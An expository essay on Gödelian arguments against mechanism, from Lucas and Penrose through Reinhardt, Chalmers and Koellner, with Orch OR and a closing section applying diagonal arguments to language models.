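By condition 2, I can prove that W is consistent, since its output is part of a set I know to be consistent. I have W's program and know that W contains arithmetic, so I can write its consistency as the arithmetical sentence Con(W) and prove it. By condition 3, W also produces Con(W). By the second theorem, W is therefore inconsistent, and so am I, which contradicts the starting point.

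At least one of the conditions must therefore fail. Lucas rejects the third, which expresses mechanism, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to reject that one rather than another. Benacerraf concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". More exactly, I cannot prove both of these claims about the program I run, that it contains arithmetic and that everything it produces is something I can prove, and hence true. I could not prove both even if I never suspected that the program was mine, for example if someone showed me a computer running it and told me that it modelled a stranger.

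Even if W and I produce the same sentences, I can prove my own consistency without being able to prove Con(W), because I know the set of sentences under two descriptions. Similarly, someone can know that the author of an anonymous letter is left-handed without knowing that her neighbour is, even if the neighbour wrote it. "What I can prove is consistent" and "what this program produces is consistent" may concern the same set, but I can infer the second from the first only if I can prove that the program produces only sentences I can prove. Watching the output doesn't help much because, as Benacerraf pointed out, someone who sees a sealed box print theorems has no reason to think he can work out its program.

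### Proof and evidence

Lucas's answer that colleagues and computers could help him find the formula deals with the easier half of the problem. Once the program is written down, constructing its Gödel sentence is routine, however long it takes. Lucas added that software could translate the program into a more readable language, which would help. The harder half is proving that the program is consistent. Other mathematicians might find a proof that Lucas could not find alone, and together they would then outdo a machine equivalent to Lucas. The mechanist can reply by naming a machine equivalent to the whole community of mathematicians, who would have no one else to ask for a proof.

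His other reply was that Benacerraf had saved mechanism by emptying it of content. In *Satan stultified*, first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) complained that when he asks which machine he is supposed to be, he is told only that he is himself. He thought mechanism should worry us only if somebody could in principle know his program and predict what he does.

This objection holds only if proof is the only way to know something. Stewart Shapiro, a philosopher of mathematics, wrote in a short mailing-list post, *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), that a person cannot prove with mathematical certainty that they are a particular machine, but may have very good inductive evidence that they are. Gödel had told Hao Wang much the same in 1972, in a remark that Krajewski quotes. He said that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and even be "empirically discoverable", though nobody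 could prove the equivalence or prove that the machine's theorems are all correct.

Suppose that neuroscientists extracted a program from a scan of Lucas's brain, and that for forty years it correctly predicted which mathematical statements he would accept. He would have about as much reason to believe the program was his as anyone has to believe a well-tested scientific theory. Because he trusts his own mathematics, he would also have reason to believe the program's consistency sentence. But that belief would rest on the scan rather than on a proof from principles he finds evident. If Lucas insisted on counting such beliefs as part of his output, he would have to give the machine the same evidence, and he could no longer claim that his output contains only truths, because good evidence is sometimes misleading.

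The logician Emil Post, who had anticipated parts of Gödel's work in the 1920s, rejected the inference that man is not a machine. He concluded only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking that man can do. Even this is slightly too strong, because someone might build such a machine by copying a brain, or by luck, and never be able to prove that it was sound.

Lucas also accused Benacerraf of a subtler fault called omega-inconsistency, which means asserting that some number has a property while being able to show, for each particular number, that it does not. The mechanist claims that some program is equivalent to Lucas, and Lucas says he can refute this for each particular program. But Lucas assumed he could check whether he can prove everything a given program produces. The output is infinite, and nobody has a general method for checking it. Lucas cannot refute the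 claim for a program whose output he cannot check, and if mechanism is true, his own program is one of these.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had drawn a more careful conclusion in his Gibbs lecture, which he gave to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951 and which was not published until 1995. He concluded that either the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations that no human proof could ever settle. He added that both might be true.

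Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the reasoning. A statement is humanly provable if an ideal mathematician, with unlimited time and memory, could prove it by any means open to the human mind. The argument assumes that only truths are humanly provable. If the first half of the disjunction is false, some program lists exactly the humanly provable statements. That list is in effect a sound formal system, so by Gödel's theorem it omits some true sentence of arithmetic. It also omits the sentence's negation, which is false. Since the list contains everything humanly provable, no human could prove or disprove the sentence, so the second half of the disjunction is true.

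This argument is safer than Lucas's because it doesn't require anyone to see that a Gödel sentence is true or to know which program is equivalent to the human mind. If such a program exists, its Gödel sentence is one of the problems that humans cannot solve. The argument does need the ideal mathematician to be consistent, since an inconsistent one would "prove" every sentence and leave nothing unsettled. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, calls relying on an assumption about the system equivalent to the mind a well-known weakness. The argument still assumes less than Lucas's, since the ideal mathematician does not have to know that they are consistent.

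Gödel was convinced that the first half is true and the second false, which is why Lucas counted him as an ally. But Gödel didn't think he had proved it. He said in the lecture, ten years before Lucas published his argument, that a finite rule might produce all the axioms we find evident. In that case we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct, and the mind's failure to understand its own workings would "wrongly appear" to it as boundlessness. That is a fair explanation of why Lucas's argument is so tempting.

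His reasons for optimism were partly mathematical. Each system's consistency can be proved in a stronger one, as PA's is in set theory, so the sentences that the incompleteness theorems supply are undecidable only relative to a given system. If human reason can keep moving to stronger systems in this way, it goes beyond every system in the sequence. This does not show that it goes beyond every possible system, because the sequence contains only systems whose soundness we already have grounds to accept, and a program equivalent to the mind would not be among them.

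Gödel also had philosophical reasons. He was a dualist and, according to Lucas, thought it obvious that minds differ from matter. In conversation with Wang, he agreed with the mathematician David Hilbert that every mathematical problem can be solved. He thought reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer while insisting that only reason could answer them. This expresses confidence in reason but gives little evidence for it. People can ask sensible questions about the distant past that can never be answered from the traces that survive.

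Gödel believed that either alternative would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, he argued, it cannot be reduced to the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. The second argument is doubtful, because people can choose every instruction in a computer program and still be unable to tell whether it will ever halt.

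### Knowing that there is a machine

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", but "humanly provable" is not a term of ordinary mathematics. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied theories that make the assumptions about it explicit. He added to the language of PA a symbol K, where Kφ means "it is knowable that φ". The theory, called epistemic arithmetic or EA, has the axioms of PA and four principles for K:

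- Every truth of logic is knowable.
- If "φ implies ψ" and φ are both knowable, so is ψ.
- If φ is knowable, φ is true.
- If φ is knowable, it is knowable that φ is knowable.

All these axioms are knowable. In particular, the knower knows that whatever it can know is true. These assumptions are generous, since most truths of logic, as Koellner remarks, contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He grants these assumptions deliberately, because the more the ideal mind can know, the easier it should be to show that no machine is its equal.

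Reinhardt made K an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does, instead of a property of the numbers that code sentences. He did this to avoid a paradox, a version of which Benacerraf put in an appendix. The paradox concerns the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence". If I could prove it, it would be true, so I could not prove it. Hence I cannot prove it. But that is what the sentence says, so I have just proved it. The contradiction comes from the principle that whatever I can prove is true, and requires no assumption about machines. Gödel's technique for building such sentences works on properties of numbers, so it does not produce this one when K is an operator. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses the same family of paradoxes against Lucas's argument, which in his view naively assumes that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes.

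Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism, which differ in what the mind knows about its own program. A sold-out lottery illustrates the difference, because before the draw a buyer knows that some ticket will win but not which one. In the table, e is the number of a program and Fₑ is what that program produces.

| Version of mechanism | In symbols | The lottery | Consistent with the axioms for K? |
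|---|---|---|---|
| Some machine is equivalent to me | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Some ticket will win | Yes |
| I know that some machine is equivalent to me | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | The buyer knows that some ticket will win | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that I know to be equivalent to me | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | There is a ticket that the buyer knows will win | No |

Reinhardt proved the first and third results in 1985. The formulas in the table are abbreviations. In the third, the exact statement has one instance for every formula φ(x) with at most the variable x free:

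∃e K ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

Here Wₑ is the set of numbers that program e lists. The second version has K and ∃e in the opposite order.

A short diagonal argument shows why the third version fails. Suppose I know which program I am. I can then write a program e that takes a number x, lists everything I can know, and halts if it finds the statement "program x never halts on input x". I know that e works this way. If e halts on its own number, then I can know that it never does, and since everything I can know is true, it never does. This is a contradiction, so e never halts on its own number. I worked this out entirely from things I know, so I can know it. But then the statement is on the list, so e finds it and halts, which is again a contradiction.

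This derivation uses both my knowledge of my program and my knowledge that whatever I can know is true. Reinhardt conjectured that no contradiction follows if I know only that I am some machine. The mathematician Timothy Carlson confirmed this in 2000. Carlson (2000), in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, showed that EA remains consistent when one adds every instance of

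K ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

Carlson split knowledge into levels and then collapsed them into one. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) reports that this method needed sophisticated results about the ordinals, and induction slightly beyond the ordinal Gentzen used for PA. Carlson's construction uses the ordinary natural numbers, which also answers Lucas's charge of omega-inconsistency. Some actual program in the construction produces exactly what is knowable, and no proof in the theory rules that program out.

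One can also keep the assumption that the machine knows its own program and give up the other one. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed such a machine. In these results, a machine "knows" a sentence if the sentence is in its output. For each number n, he wrote down a theory containing arithmetic, principles for K, and the statement that what is knowable is exactly what program n lists. This statement is false for many n. But a program computable from n can list the theory's consequences, so Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which also explains how a program can print its own text, guarantees an n for which program n lists exactly those consequences. For that n, the statement is true. The resulting machine knows its own code, and everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true.

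Gödel had told Wang that if a computer equivalent to mathematical intuition exists, either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. Carlson's result shows that not knowing the specification is enough to avoid contradiction, and Alexander's shows that not knowing that the machine works correctly is also enough. The restriction applies only to self-knowledge. Alexander describes collections of machines in which each knows the exact code of all the others and also knows that those below it in a certain ordering are truthful. So another mind could in principle prove facts about me that I cannot prove.

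### Can anyone prove either half?

Adding a notion of truth to EA gives a theory called EAT, in which Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in 1986. EAT does not prove the disjunction's first half, that no machine equals the mind, because Reinhardt had also shown that EAT is consistent with the existence of a machine that does. Koellner argues that EAT contains every assumption that Lucas, and Penrose in his first book, explicitly make. If so, their conclusion doesn't follow from those assumptions.

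They could add a premise, such as the obvious one that the ideal mind can tell whether any given formal system is consistent. Koellner tests this on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no number has a certain checkable property. If it were false, PA could verify a counterexample by calculation, so PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether that system was consistent, and reflecting on Gödel's theorem did not help to settle it. No program can decide all questions of this form, so the premise already assumes that the ideal mind is not a machine.

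Lucas said that his argument was a procedure and not a single proof, but Krajewski's theorem from the previous section rules out any such procedure whose answers a computable rule fixes in advance. Some readers have objected that a mind that is not a machine need not follow a computable rule. Krajewski replies that Lucas and Penrose do use a computable construction, and that allowing any other kind of answer would assume the power they want to prove. Krajewski (2007) concluded that every variant of the argument leads to a vicious circle, an inconsistency or the acceptance of a false statement. These objections do not show that mechanism is true, but they leave open the possibility of a robot, which Krajewski named Luke, with all the mathematical abilities of the human mind.

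Gödel thought that resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would yield a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. EAT avoids these paradoxes by applying "true" only to sentences that do not contain the word. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, studied a theory called DTK, which lifts this restriction on truth and the corresponding one on knowability. DTK also proves the disjunction, but it can neither prove nor refute either half. Strengthening the principles for knowability does not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either.

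He also doubts that the question is well posed. Mathematicians agree on what a formal system is and largely on how truth in arithmetic behaves, but they have no such agreement about what an ideal human mind could prove. Koellner accepted the idealization to argue on Lucas and Penrose's terms, and compared this to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally from an implausible beginning.

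## Penrose's second argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Roger Penrose gave an argument close to Lucas's, but with Turing's halting theorem in place of Gödel's theorem. It faces the same objections. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he replied to twenty of them and added a new argument, designed to work even if nobody can tell which program they are. The journal *PSYCHE* published nine commentaries on the book, but only the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the new argument in detail.

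### Algorithms that nobody could know to be sound

Penrose's version of Gödel's theorem concerns a program A that detects computations that never end. A takes a pair of numbers (q, n) and halts only if program number q never halts on input n. One can use A to write a program that takes a single number n and runs A on (n, n). This program also has a number, say k. On input k, program k runs A on (k, k), so if A halted, program k would halt too. But A halts on (k, k) only if program k never halts on input k. So neither A nor program k halts, and A fails to detect a computation that never ends.

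Anyone who knows that A makes no mistakes can follow this reasoning and conclude that program k never halts on input k. Penrose inferred that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find truths. Chalmers (1995) accepted this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. The conclusion agrees with Benacerraf's result, and mechanists can still say that human reasoning follows a sound program that humans cannot recognise as sound.

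Penrose tried to exclude this possibility too. If a formal system F captures human mathematics, he argued, we can see that its axioms are true, and we would hardly rely on rules of inference we find dubious. We could therefore check that F is sound. Chalmers replied that a program simulating a whole brain would not consist of recognisable axioms and rules. Logicians can construct a formal system with the same output, but its "rules" may be as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they are valid.

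In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, his reply to the commentaries, Penrose (1996) said he had meant only that such an algorithm is very implausible. His reason was that it would have to settle questions that go beyond standard set theory, an ability that was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thought natural selection had instead favoured a general capacity for understanding. That seems right, but a mechanist can agree, since a general capacity for reasoning could be computational and still extend to set theory.

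He also pointed out that a robot mathematician might be too complicated to understand even if the procedures for building it, such as neural networks and simulated evolution, were well known. One could use these procedures to specify a formal system that produces the robot's theorems. This doesn't show that the theorems are true, but in the new argument the robot itself asserts that they are.

### The argument line by line

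In the book, the argument is a dialogue between a robot and its designer, but it is easier to follow with an idealized human mathematician as the speaker. "I am F" means that F proves exactly what human methods of mathematical proof can establish in principle.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Whatever I can prove is true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
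4. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved that if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
6. If I am F, then F proves everything I can prove, including the conditional in step 5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

Nothing depends on which system F is, so the conclusion would hold for every formal system.

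The standard objection to Lucas was that a human can prove only a conditional, which the machine can also prove. Penrose uses this fact to reach his contradiction, which depends on F proving the conditional in step 5. He needs F′ because, with F alone, the speaker would derive G(F) from "I am F", and it would follow only that F′ proves G(F). F′ can do so without contradiction because it is a stronger system than F.

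The speaker does not have to check that F is sound or know that he is F. Chalmers's summary starts from "I know that I am F", so it shows only that I cannot know which system I am. Penrose insisted that supposing "I am F" is enough. If he is right, the argument refutes mechanism itself, whereas Benacerraf's result only limits what a machine can know about itself.

The online essay *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* objects that a brain could come to understand that G(F′) is true through a computation that looks nothing like a proof of G(F′). That is a fair point about the program running in the brain. But Penrose defines F by what people can establish, so F's output already includes anything they come to know in this way.

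### Feferman's corrections

Steps 2 to 4 depend on the word "sound". In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman distinguished two senses in which Penrose had used it. In the weak sense, a sound system proves no false statement of the form "this computation never halts", which Penrose calls a P-sentence. In the strong sense, it proves no false arithmetical statement at all. Gödel's theorem requires only weak soundness, which amounts to consistency for systems containing Peano arithmetic (PA).

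Penrose also built his argument around a sentence stating that F is omega-consistent, which he mistook for a P-sentence. Its form is more complicated, and the argument needs only the ordinary consistency sentence. He claimed that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to it always gives another consistent system. Aaronson's "self-hating theory", PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", is a counterexample. Its Gödel sentence implies that PA is consistent, so adding it produces a contradiction.

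Feferman judged that these errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's conclusions, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman himself thought a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, because mathematicians do not find proofs by mechanical search, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

### Chalmers's diagnosis

Chalmers thought the new argument avoided the obvious flaws of earlier ones. He eventually traced the contradiction to the assumption that a reasoner knows its own reasoning is sound. With help from the commentator Daryl McCullough, he adapted a result of the logician Martin Löb to show that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any mention of machines.

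Let B(A) mean that I believe A beyond doubt. Chalmers assumed that I can do basic arithmetic and that four things hold:

- If I can assert A, I can also assert B(A).
- I can assert that if I believe both A and "A implies C", then I believe C.
- I can assert that if I believe A, then I believe that I believe A.
- I can assert that I do not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's technique gives a sentence N that is provably equivalent to "I do not believe N". I can now reason as follows.

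1. Suppose I believe N. Since I know what N is equivalent to, I also believe that I do not believe N.
2. By the third assumption, I believe that I do believe N. So I believe a contradiction.
3. By the fourth assumption, I do not believe a contradiction. So I do not believe N.
4. N is equivalent to what I have just concluded, so I can assert N.
5. By the first assumption, I can then assert that I believe N, which contradicts step 3.

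No step in the derivation requires that a program could list my beliefs, so the contradiction arises for any reasoner that meets the assumptions, even an immaterial soul. Penrose derived a contradiction from "I am F" and my knowledge that I am sound, and he rejected "I am F". But a contradiction follows even without "I am F", so his argument gives no reason to reject "I am F". Chalmers would instead give up the assumption that I know I am sound. He wrote that perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know it beyond doubt.

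This is close to the paradox in Benacerraf's appendix, and there is more than one way to avoid it. Reinhardt's epistemic arithmetic, described in the previous section, lets the knower know that whatever it can know is true, but the system's language cannot express sentences like N. Chalmers's derivation shows that Penrose cannot assume self-trust for every sentence he can formulate, but given Reinhardt's system, it does not prove that self-trust is always at fault.

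Other commentators doubted step 2 because mathematicians make mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error nobody found until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can establish in principle. He warned that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its foundations. Feferman's review suggests that science would survive a contradiction high up in set theory, because all the mathematics it uses can apparently be carried out in a system that is consistent if PA is.

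### Can Penrose restrict what he trusts?

Penrose replied to Chalmers by limiting what the reasoner may assert. He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. It may notice privately that all its assertions are true. No contradiction follows, because N is not a P-sentence for this reasoner. No program can list what this reasoner believes, so "I do not believe N" is not a statement about a computation that never halts. Penrose compared the restriction to the way set theorists avoid paradox by not reasoning about a set of all sets, and said he had followed the restriction in the book.

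The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself about a limited class of statements. But the same restriction makes Penrose's argument fail. The philosopher Johannes Stern makes this point for the similar case of arithmetical sentences in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*. Suppose "I am F" now means only that F proves the same P-sentences as I do. The conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)" is a statement about me and not a P-sentence, so F need not prove it, and step 6 fails.

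Step 3 also fails. A system whose provable P-sentences are all true could still prove the false statement "if I am F, then 0 = 1". Adding the true statement "I am F" would then let it prove that 0 = 1.

Penrose could try to keep the outputs simple by counting every P-sentence that I can derive from a hypothesis. G(F′) is a P-sentence, and I derive it from "I am F". But he would then need the principle that any P-sentence I derive from a true hypothesis is true. This principle is also contradictory when applied to all hypotheses. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "I can derive 0 = 1 from M". If M is true, I can derive 0 = 1 from it, so by the principle 0 = 1. I have now derived 0 = 1 from M, so M is true, and therefore 0 = 1.

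Penrose would therefore have to show that "I am F" is a safe hypothesis even though M is not. Stern notes that logicians have found it very hard to separate paradoxical sentences from harmless ones, and that Koellner's work counts against treating the conditional in step 5 as harmless in general. Penrose also suggested repeating the argument for more complicated classes of sentences. Stern replies that the same problem returns at each level, and refers to similar remarks by Stewart Shapiro in 2003.

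### Theories of truth and knowledge

Writing out the whole argument in a formal theory leads to the same difficulty. Stern needs two principles to do this: whatever I can prove is true, and I can prove whatever the theory proves. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these principles are inconsistent if they apply to all sentences, including sentences about what I can prove. In that case, both Penrose's conclusion and its negation follow from them.

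Koellner's reconstruction adds a notion of truth. Step 3 then relies on the principles that a statement is true if it holds and that valid inference leads from truths to truths. Step 4 needs the usual account of truth for arithmetical sentences, which says that such a sentence is true exactly when it holds. Stern points out that these three principles are also inconsistent together, though each seems obvious, for reasons related to the liar paradox.

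Koellner's theory DTK avoids the inconsistency by allowing indeterminate sentences, which are neither true nor false. One may infer that a proved sentence is true or knowable only if one can also prove that it is determinate. Koellner found that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK because two of its steps make such inferences from indeterminate sentences.

Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, argued that both steps are legitimate if "I am F" concerns only arithmetical sentences. The conclusion is then weaker than Penrose's: if F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that humans can know, humans can also know some non-arithmetical truth that F cannot derive. In a sequel, *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they stressed that this makes the mind different from a machine but not superior to it.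 A machine could even prove arithmetical sentences that humans cannot know, although humans could then never know that the machine was consistent.

This saves part of Penrose's argument, but only if DTK's principles about knowledge are true of human beings. A mechanist can instead take the result as evidence that no actual mind satisfies those principles.

Stern presents a proof that refutes mechanism outright within a consistent theory of truth, but finds it unconvincing. The proof uses a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is not true. Classical logic proves "the liar sentence or its negation", but the theory does not allow this statement to be true. A mind equivalent to a formal system with classical logic would know the statement, and everything a mind knows is true, so no such mind exists. The proof never uses the fact that a program can list the system's theorems,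 so it would equally exclude a non-mechanical mind that accepted all of classical logic.

The logician Per Lindström also judged Penrose's new argument inconclusive. In *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism* (1998), Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had argued more generally that Penrose relies on ambiguities between precise and imprecise senses of his key terms. For example, "what I can prove" in step 2 means whatever sound mathematical reasoning can establish, so it is natural to say that all of it is true. In step 6 it has to be a definite set of sentences, some of them about the set itself, and it is no longer obvious that every sentence in the set is true.

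### Non-computable physics and Orch OR

Penrose drew conclusions about brains, although his argument concerns an ideal mathematician. He conceded that it may seem reasonable to think actual mathematicians are computational even if their ideal is not, but he found it hard to explain how they could then recognise such an ideal and come closer to it. However, programs can approach things that they cannot fully compute. For example, a program that runs all other programs side by side can list more and more of those that halt, although no program can decide for every program whether it halts.

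If human understanding is not computable and brains are physical, some physical process must be non-computable. Penrose looked for this process in a theory that physicists have yet to develop. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but a measurement always gives a single state. Penrose proposed that superpositions collapse to a single state by themselves. Each state would curve space and time differently, which would make the superposition unstable.

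The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff read *The Emperor's New Mind* and suggested that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. They are built from tubulin, a protein that can change its shape. In the theory he and Penrose developed, called Orch OR (for "orchestrated objective reduction"), tubulin molecules across thousands of neurons or more enter a shared superposition. When it collapses, one pattern of shapes remains, and this pattern can alter the strength of connections between neurons. Penrose located the non-computable element in the choice of pattern rather than in the timing of the collapse.

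The theory is highly speculative. Penrose acknowledged that no one had found the physical law he needed, and that in a closely related model by other physicists the choice is random. The commentator Stanley Klein doubted that superpositions could survive in warm, flexible brain tissue or spread from one neuron to the next, and Penrose agreed that this would be an extraordinary challenge. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would disappear at least ten billion times too fast to matter for the firing of neurons. Hameroff and his colleagues objected that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. They estimated that the superpositions would last about ten million times longer than Tegmark had calculated, but this was still far short of the 25 milliseconds they were aiming for.

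Maudlin's *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995) criticised the step to physics and set aside the question of mathematical understanding. In his reply, Penrose took the objection to be the one Boyer had made to Lucas, that some program could reproduce a person's finite output. He answered that astronomers also have finitely many observations of the planets, and nobody concludes from this that they can't learn about the laws of motion.

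A more serious problem is that the missing physics would have to be more than non-computable. Turing described machines with an "oracle" that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. Diagonal arguments apply to these machines too, and to a long series of more powerful ones. Penrose accepted that, by his reasoning, the mind cannot be any of them, and inferred that the missing physics must be stranger still. Chalmers's derivation suggests a simpler explanation. If the assumptions about self-trust are contradictory on their own, they will seem to refute any exact description of the mind, whether or not it is computable.

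### Consciousness without Gödel

Penrose combines three claims: human minds can establish truths that no machine can, physics is non-computable, and machines cannot be conscious. None of them requires the other two. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but as a dualist he did not need new physics to explain this. Physics could contain a non-computable process that plays no part in the brain. A computer might do everything a person does without having any experiences, a position that Penrose lists in *Shadows of the Mind*.

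Chalmers distinguished what it takes to simulate a brain's behaviour from what gives rise to awareness and what would explain it. The Gödelian argument applies at most to simulation. Penrose admitted that he could argue for non-computable ingredients only in the case of understanding, though he thought other aspects of consciousness needed them too. He added that scientists judge by what they can observe from outside, so they would suspect that a system with all the outward effects of consciousness was conscious.

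Even a proof that machines cannot match human mathematics would not settle whether they can be conscious, since most people cannot follow Gödel's theorem and are still conscious. Someone can also doubt that a computation can have experiences without having any opinion about the Gödelian argument. Orch OR does not remove that doubt because, as Chalmers objected, it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to experience than why computations should.

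## Does a language model have a Gödel sentence?

Lucas and Penrose both start from the premise that a machine doing mathematics amounts to a formal system. This fairly describes an early theorem-proving program, whose programmers gave it axioms and rules. A language model has no list of axioms, so it is less clear what the premise means. The formal system could be the program that runs the model or the set of statements the model asserts, and Gödel's theorem applies differently to each.

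### The program and its assertions

Running a language model is a calculation. Peano arithmetic (PA) can describe every step of it, so it can prove statements like "given this prompt, the program prints 7". Such a statement is true even if 7 is the wrong answer to the question in the prompt. A formal system that describes the program can therefore be sound even if the model makes many mistakes.

Lucas's argument depends on which statements the model puts forward as true. Koellner also worked with outputs, and used "mechanism" for the claim that an ideal mind and an ideal machine could have the same mathematical outputs, though he stressed that he did not consider this an adequate analysis of what it means to mechanise the mind. For a language model, the output must first be defined. Suppose that the model asserts a sentence if it answers "yes" when asked whether the sentence is true. Gödel's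 theorem applies to the set of asserted sentences only if the set is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and includes everything that follows logically from its members.

The set of sentences a language model accepts falls short of the consistent theory that Gödel's theorem requires. A model may answer "yes" to a statement in one conversation and "yes" to its negation in another. It may accept two premises and reject a conclusion that follows from them. If its prompts have a maximum length, it can accept only finitely many sentences, whereas every theory has infinitely many theorems. The set also changes whenever developers retrain the model, and it can change from one run to the next if the software picks tokens at random.

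One could add to the model's assertions everything that follows from them. A program can list the enlarged set, so it is the set of theorems of some formal system. But if the original assertions contain a single contradiction, the enlarged set contains every sentence, so the system has no unprovable truths. Lucas had the same problem with human assertions, which include mistakes.

### A sentence that the model cannot get right

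A diagonal argument still works on a language model directly, without treating its assertions as a theory. It applies to a system M, made up of a particular model and a fixed prompt that asks whether a given sentence is true and allows the replies "yes", "no" and "I don't know". M always chooses the most probable next token and stops after at most 10,000 tokens, so it produces one definite result for each sentence after a finite calculation.

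We can use the first section's construction of the Gödel sentence to build a sentence about M. As before, let d(x) be the number of the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with x. The formula "M does not answer 'yes' to sentence number d(x)" has a number, say k. Filling its blank with k gives a sentence D, and d(k) is the number of D. So D is true exactly when M does not answer "yes" to D.

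| M's reply to D | Is D true? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | No | M asserts a falsehood |
| "No" | Yes | M denies a truth |
| "I don't know", or no reply in time | Yes | M misses a truth |

M has no reply that is both correct and complete. (Written out in arithmetic, D would contain all of the model's parameters and would be far too long for the prompt. In that case M does not answer "yes", so D is true and M has missed it. To give M a fairer chance, D can refer to the file in which the parameters are stored.)

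The argument requires only that M's behaviour is fixed and computable, whatever M's training, size or consistency. It therefore works equally well on a lookup table, a chess program or a model a thousand times larger. A similar argument applies if M chooses tokens at random. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly when the probability that M answers "yes" to it is below one half. If the probability is below one half, D is true, but M fails to answer "yes" more often than not. Otherwise D is false, and M answers "yes" at least half the time.

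A person can be put in this position too. Someone who has one minute to press a button marked "yes" cannot correctly press it to affirm the sentence "You will not press the button in the next minute", which resembles the Whiteley sentence.

D is much easier to settle than the Gödel sentence of PA, because anyone can run M on D and see the reply. If M answers "I don't know", D is true, and PA can prove it by tracing the run step by step. A different model, given the record of the run, can correctly answer "yes". So can the same model with a limit of 20,000 tokens, because D is about the version that stops at 10,000, though the longer-running version has its own sentence that it cannot answer correctly. M may even write in its intermediate reasoning that it is about to decline and that D is therefore true, but it still cannot give "yes" as its answer.

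D also gives a more general reason why M's assertions do not form the kind of theory Gödel's theorem requires. Suppose M could take prompts of any length, and that the sentences to which it answers "yes" were consistent, included PA and were closed under logical deduction. If M answered "yes" to D, PA would prove that it did and therefore that D is false, so M would accept both D and its negation. If M did not answer "yes" to D, PA would prove that too, and therefore prove D, so M would have to accept D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no responder that always stops with an answer or a refusal can accept exactly the theorems of a consistent theory containing PA. A program that lists the theorems of PA avoids this problem because it need not report that a sentence is not a theorem.

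This is a worst-case result about one artificial sentence, and it does not estimate how often M is wrong about anything else. However, several theorems about hallucination extend the same construction to infinitely many questions.

### Reasoners that change their minds

M gives one answer and stops, but a machine that goes on searching might revise its answers, as mathematicians do. In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently described what such a machine can achieve. It may change its answer to a question any finite number of times, and only its final answer counts. Putnam called the properties that a machine can decide in this way trial-and-error predicates.

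Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* gives the example of a machine that tests whether an axiom system is consistent. The machine starts with the answer "yes" and lists the system's theorems. If it finds a contradiction, it changes its answer to "no" and stops. Its final answer is always right, but if the system is consistent, no stage of the search establishes that the answer is final. The same method eventually settles on the right answer to the halting problem, starting with "no" and switching to "yes" if the program halts. This is compatible with Turing's theorem, which rules out a program that always stops with the right answer.

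Robert Jeroslow applied this idea to whole theories in 1975. In what he called an experimental logic, a mechanical rule determines which justifications the system accepts for each formula at each stage, and the system may later withdraw a justification. A formula is recurring if the system accepts some justification for it at infinitely many stages. It is stable if, from some stage on, the system always accepts the same justification for it. The logic is convergent if every recurring formula is stable. The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the sets that a trial-and-error machine can decide.

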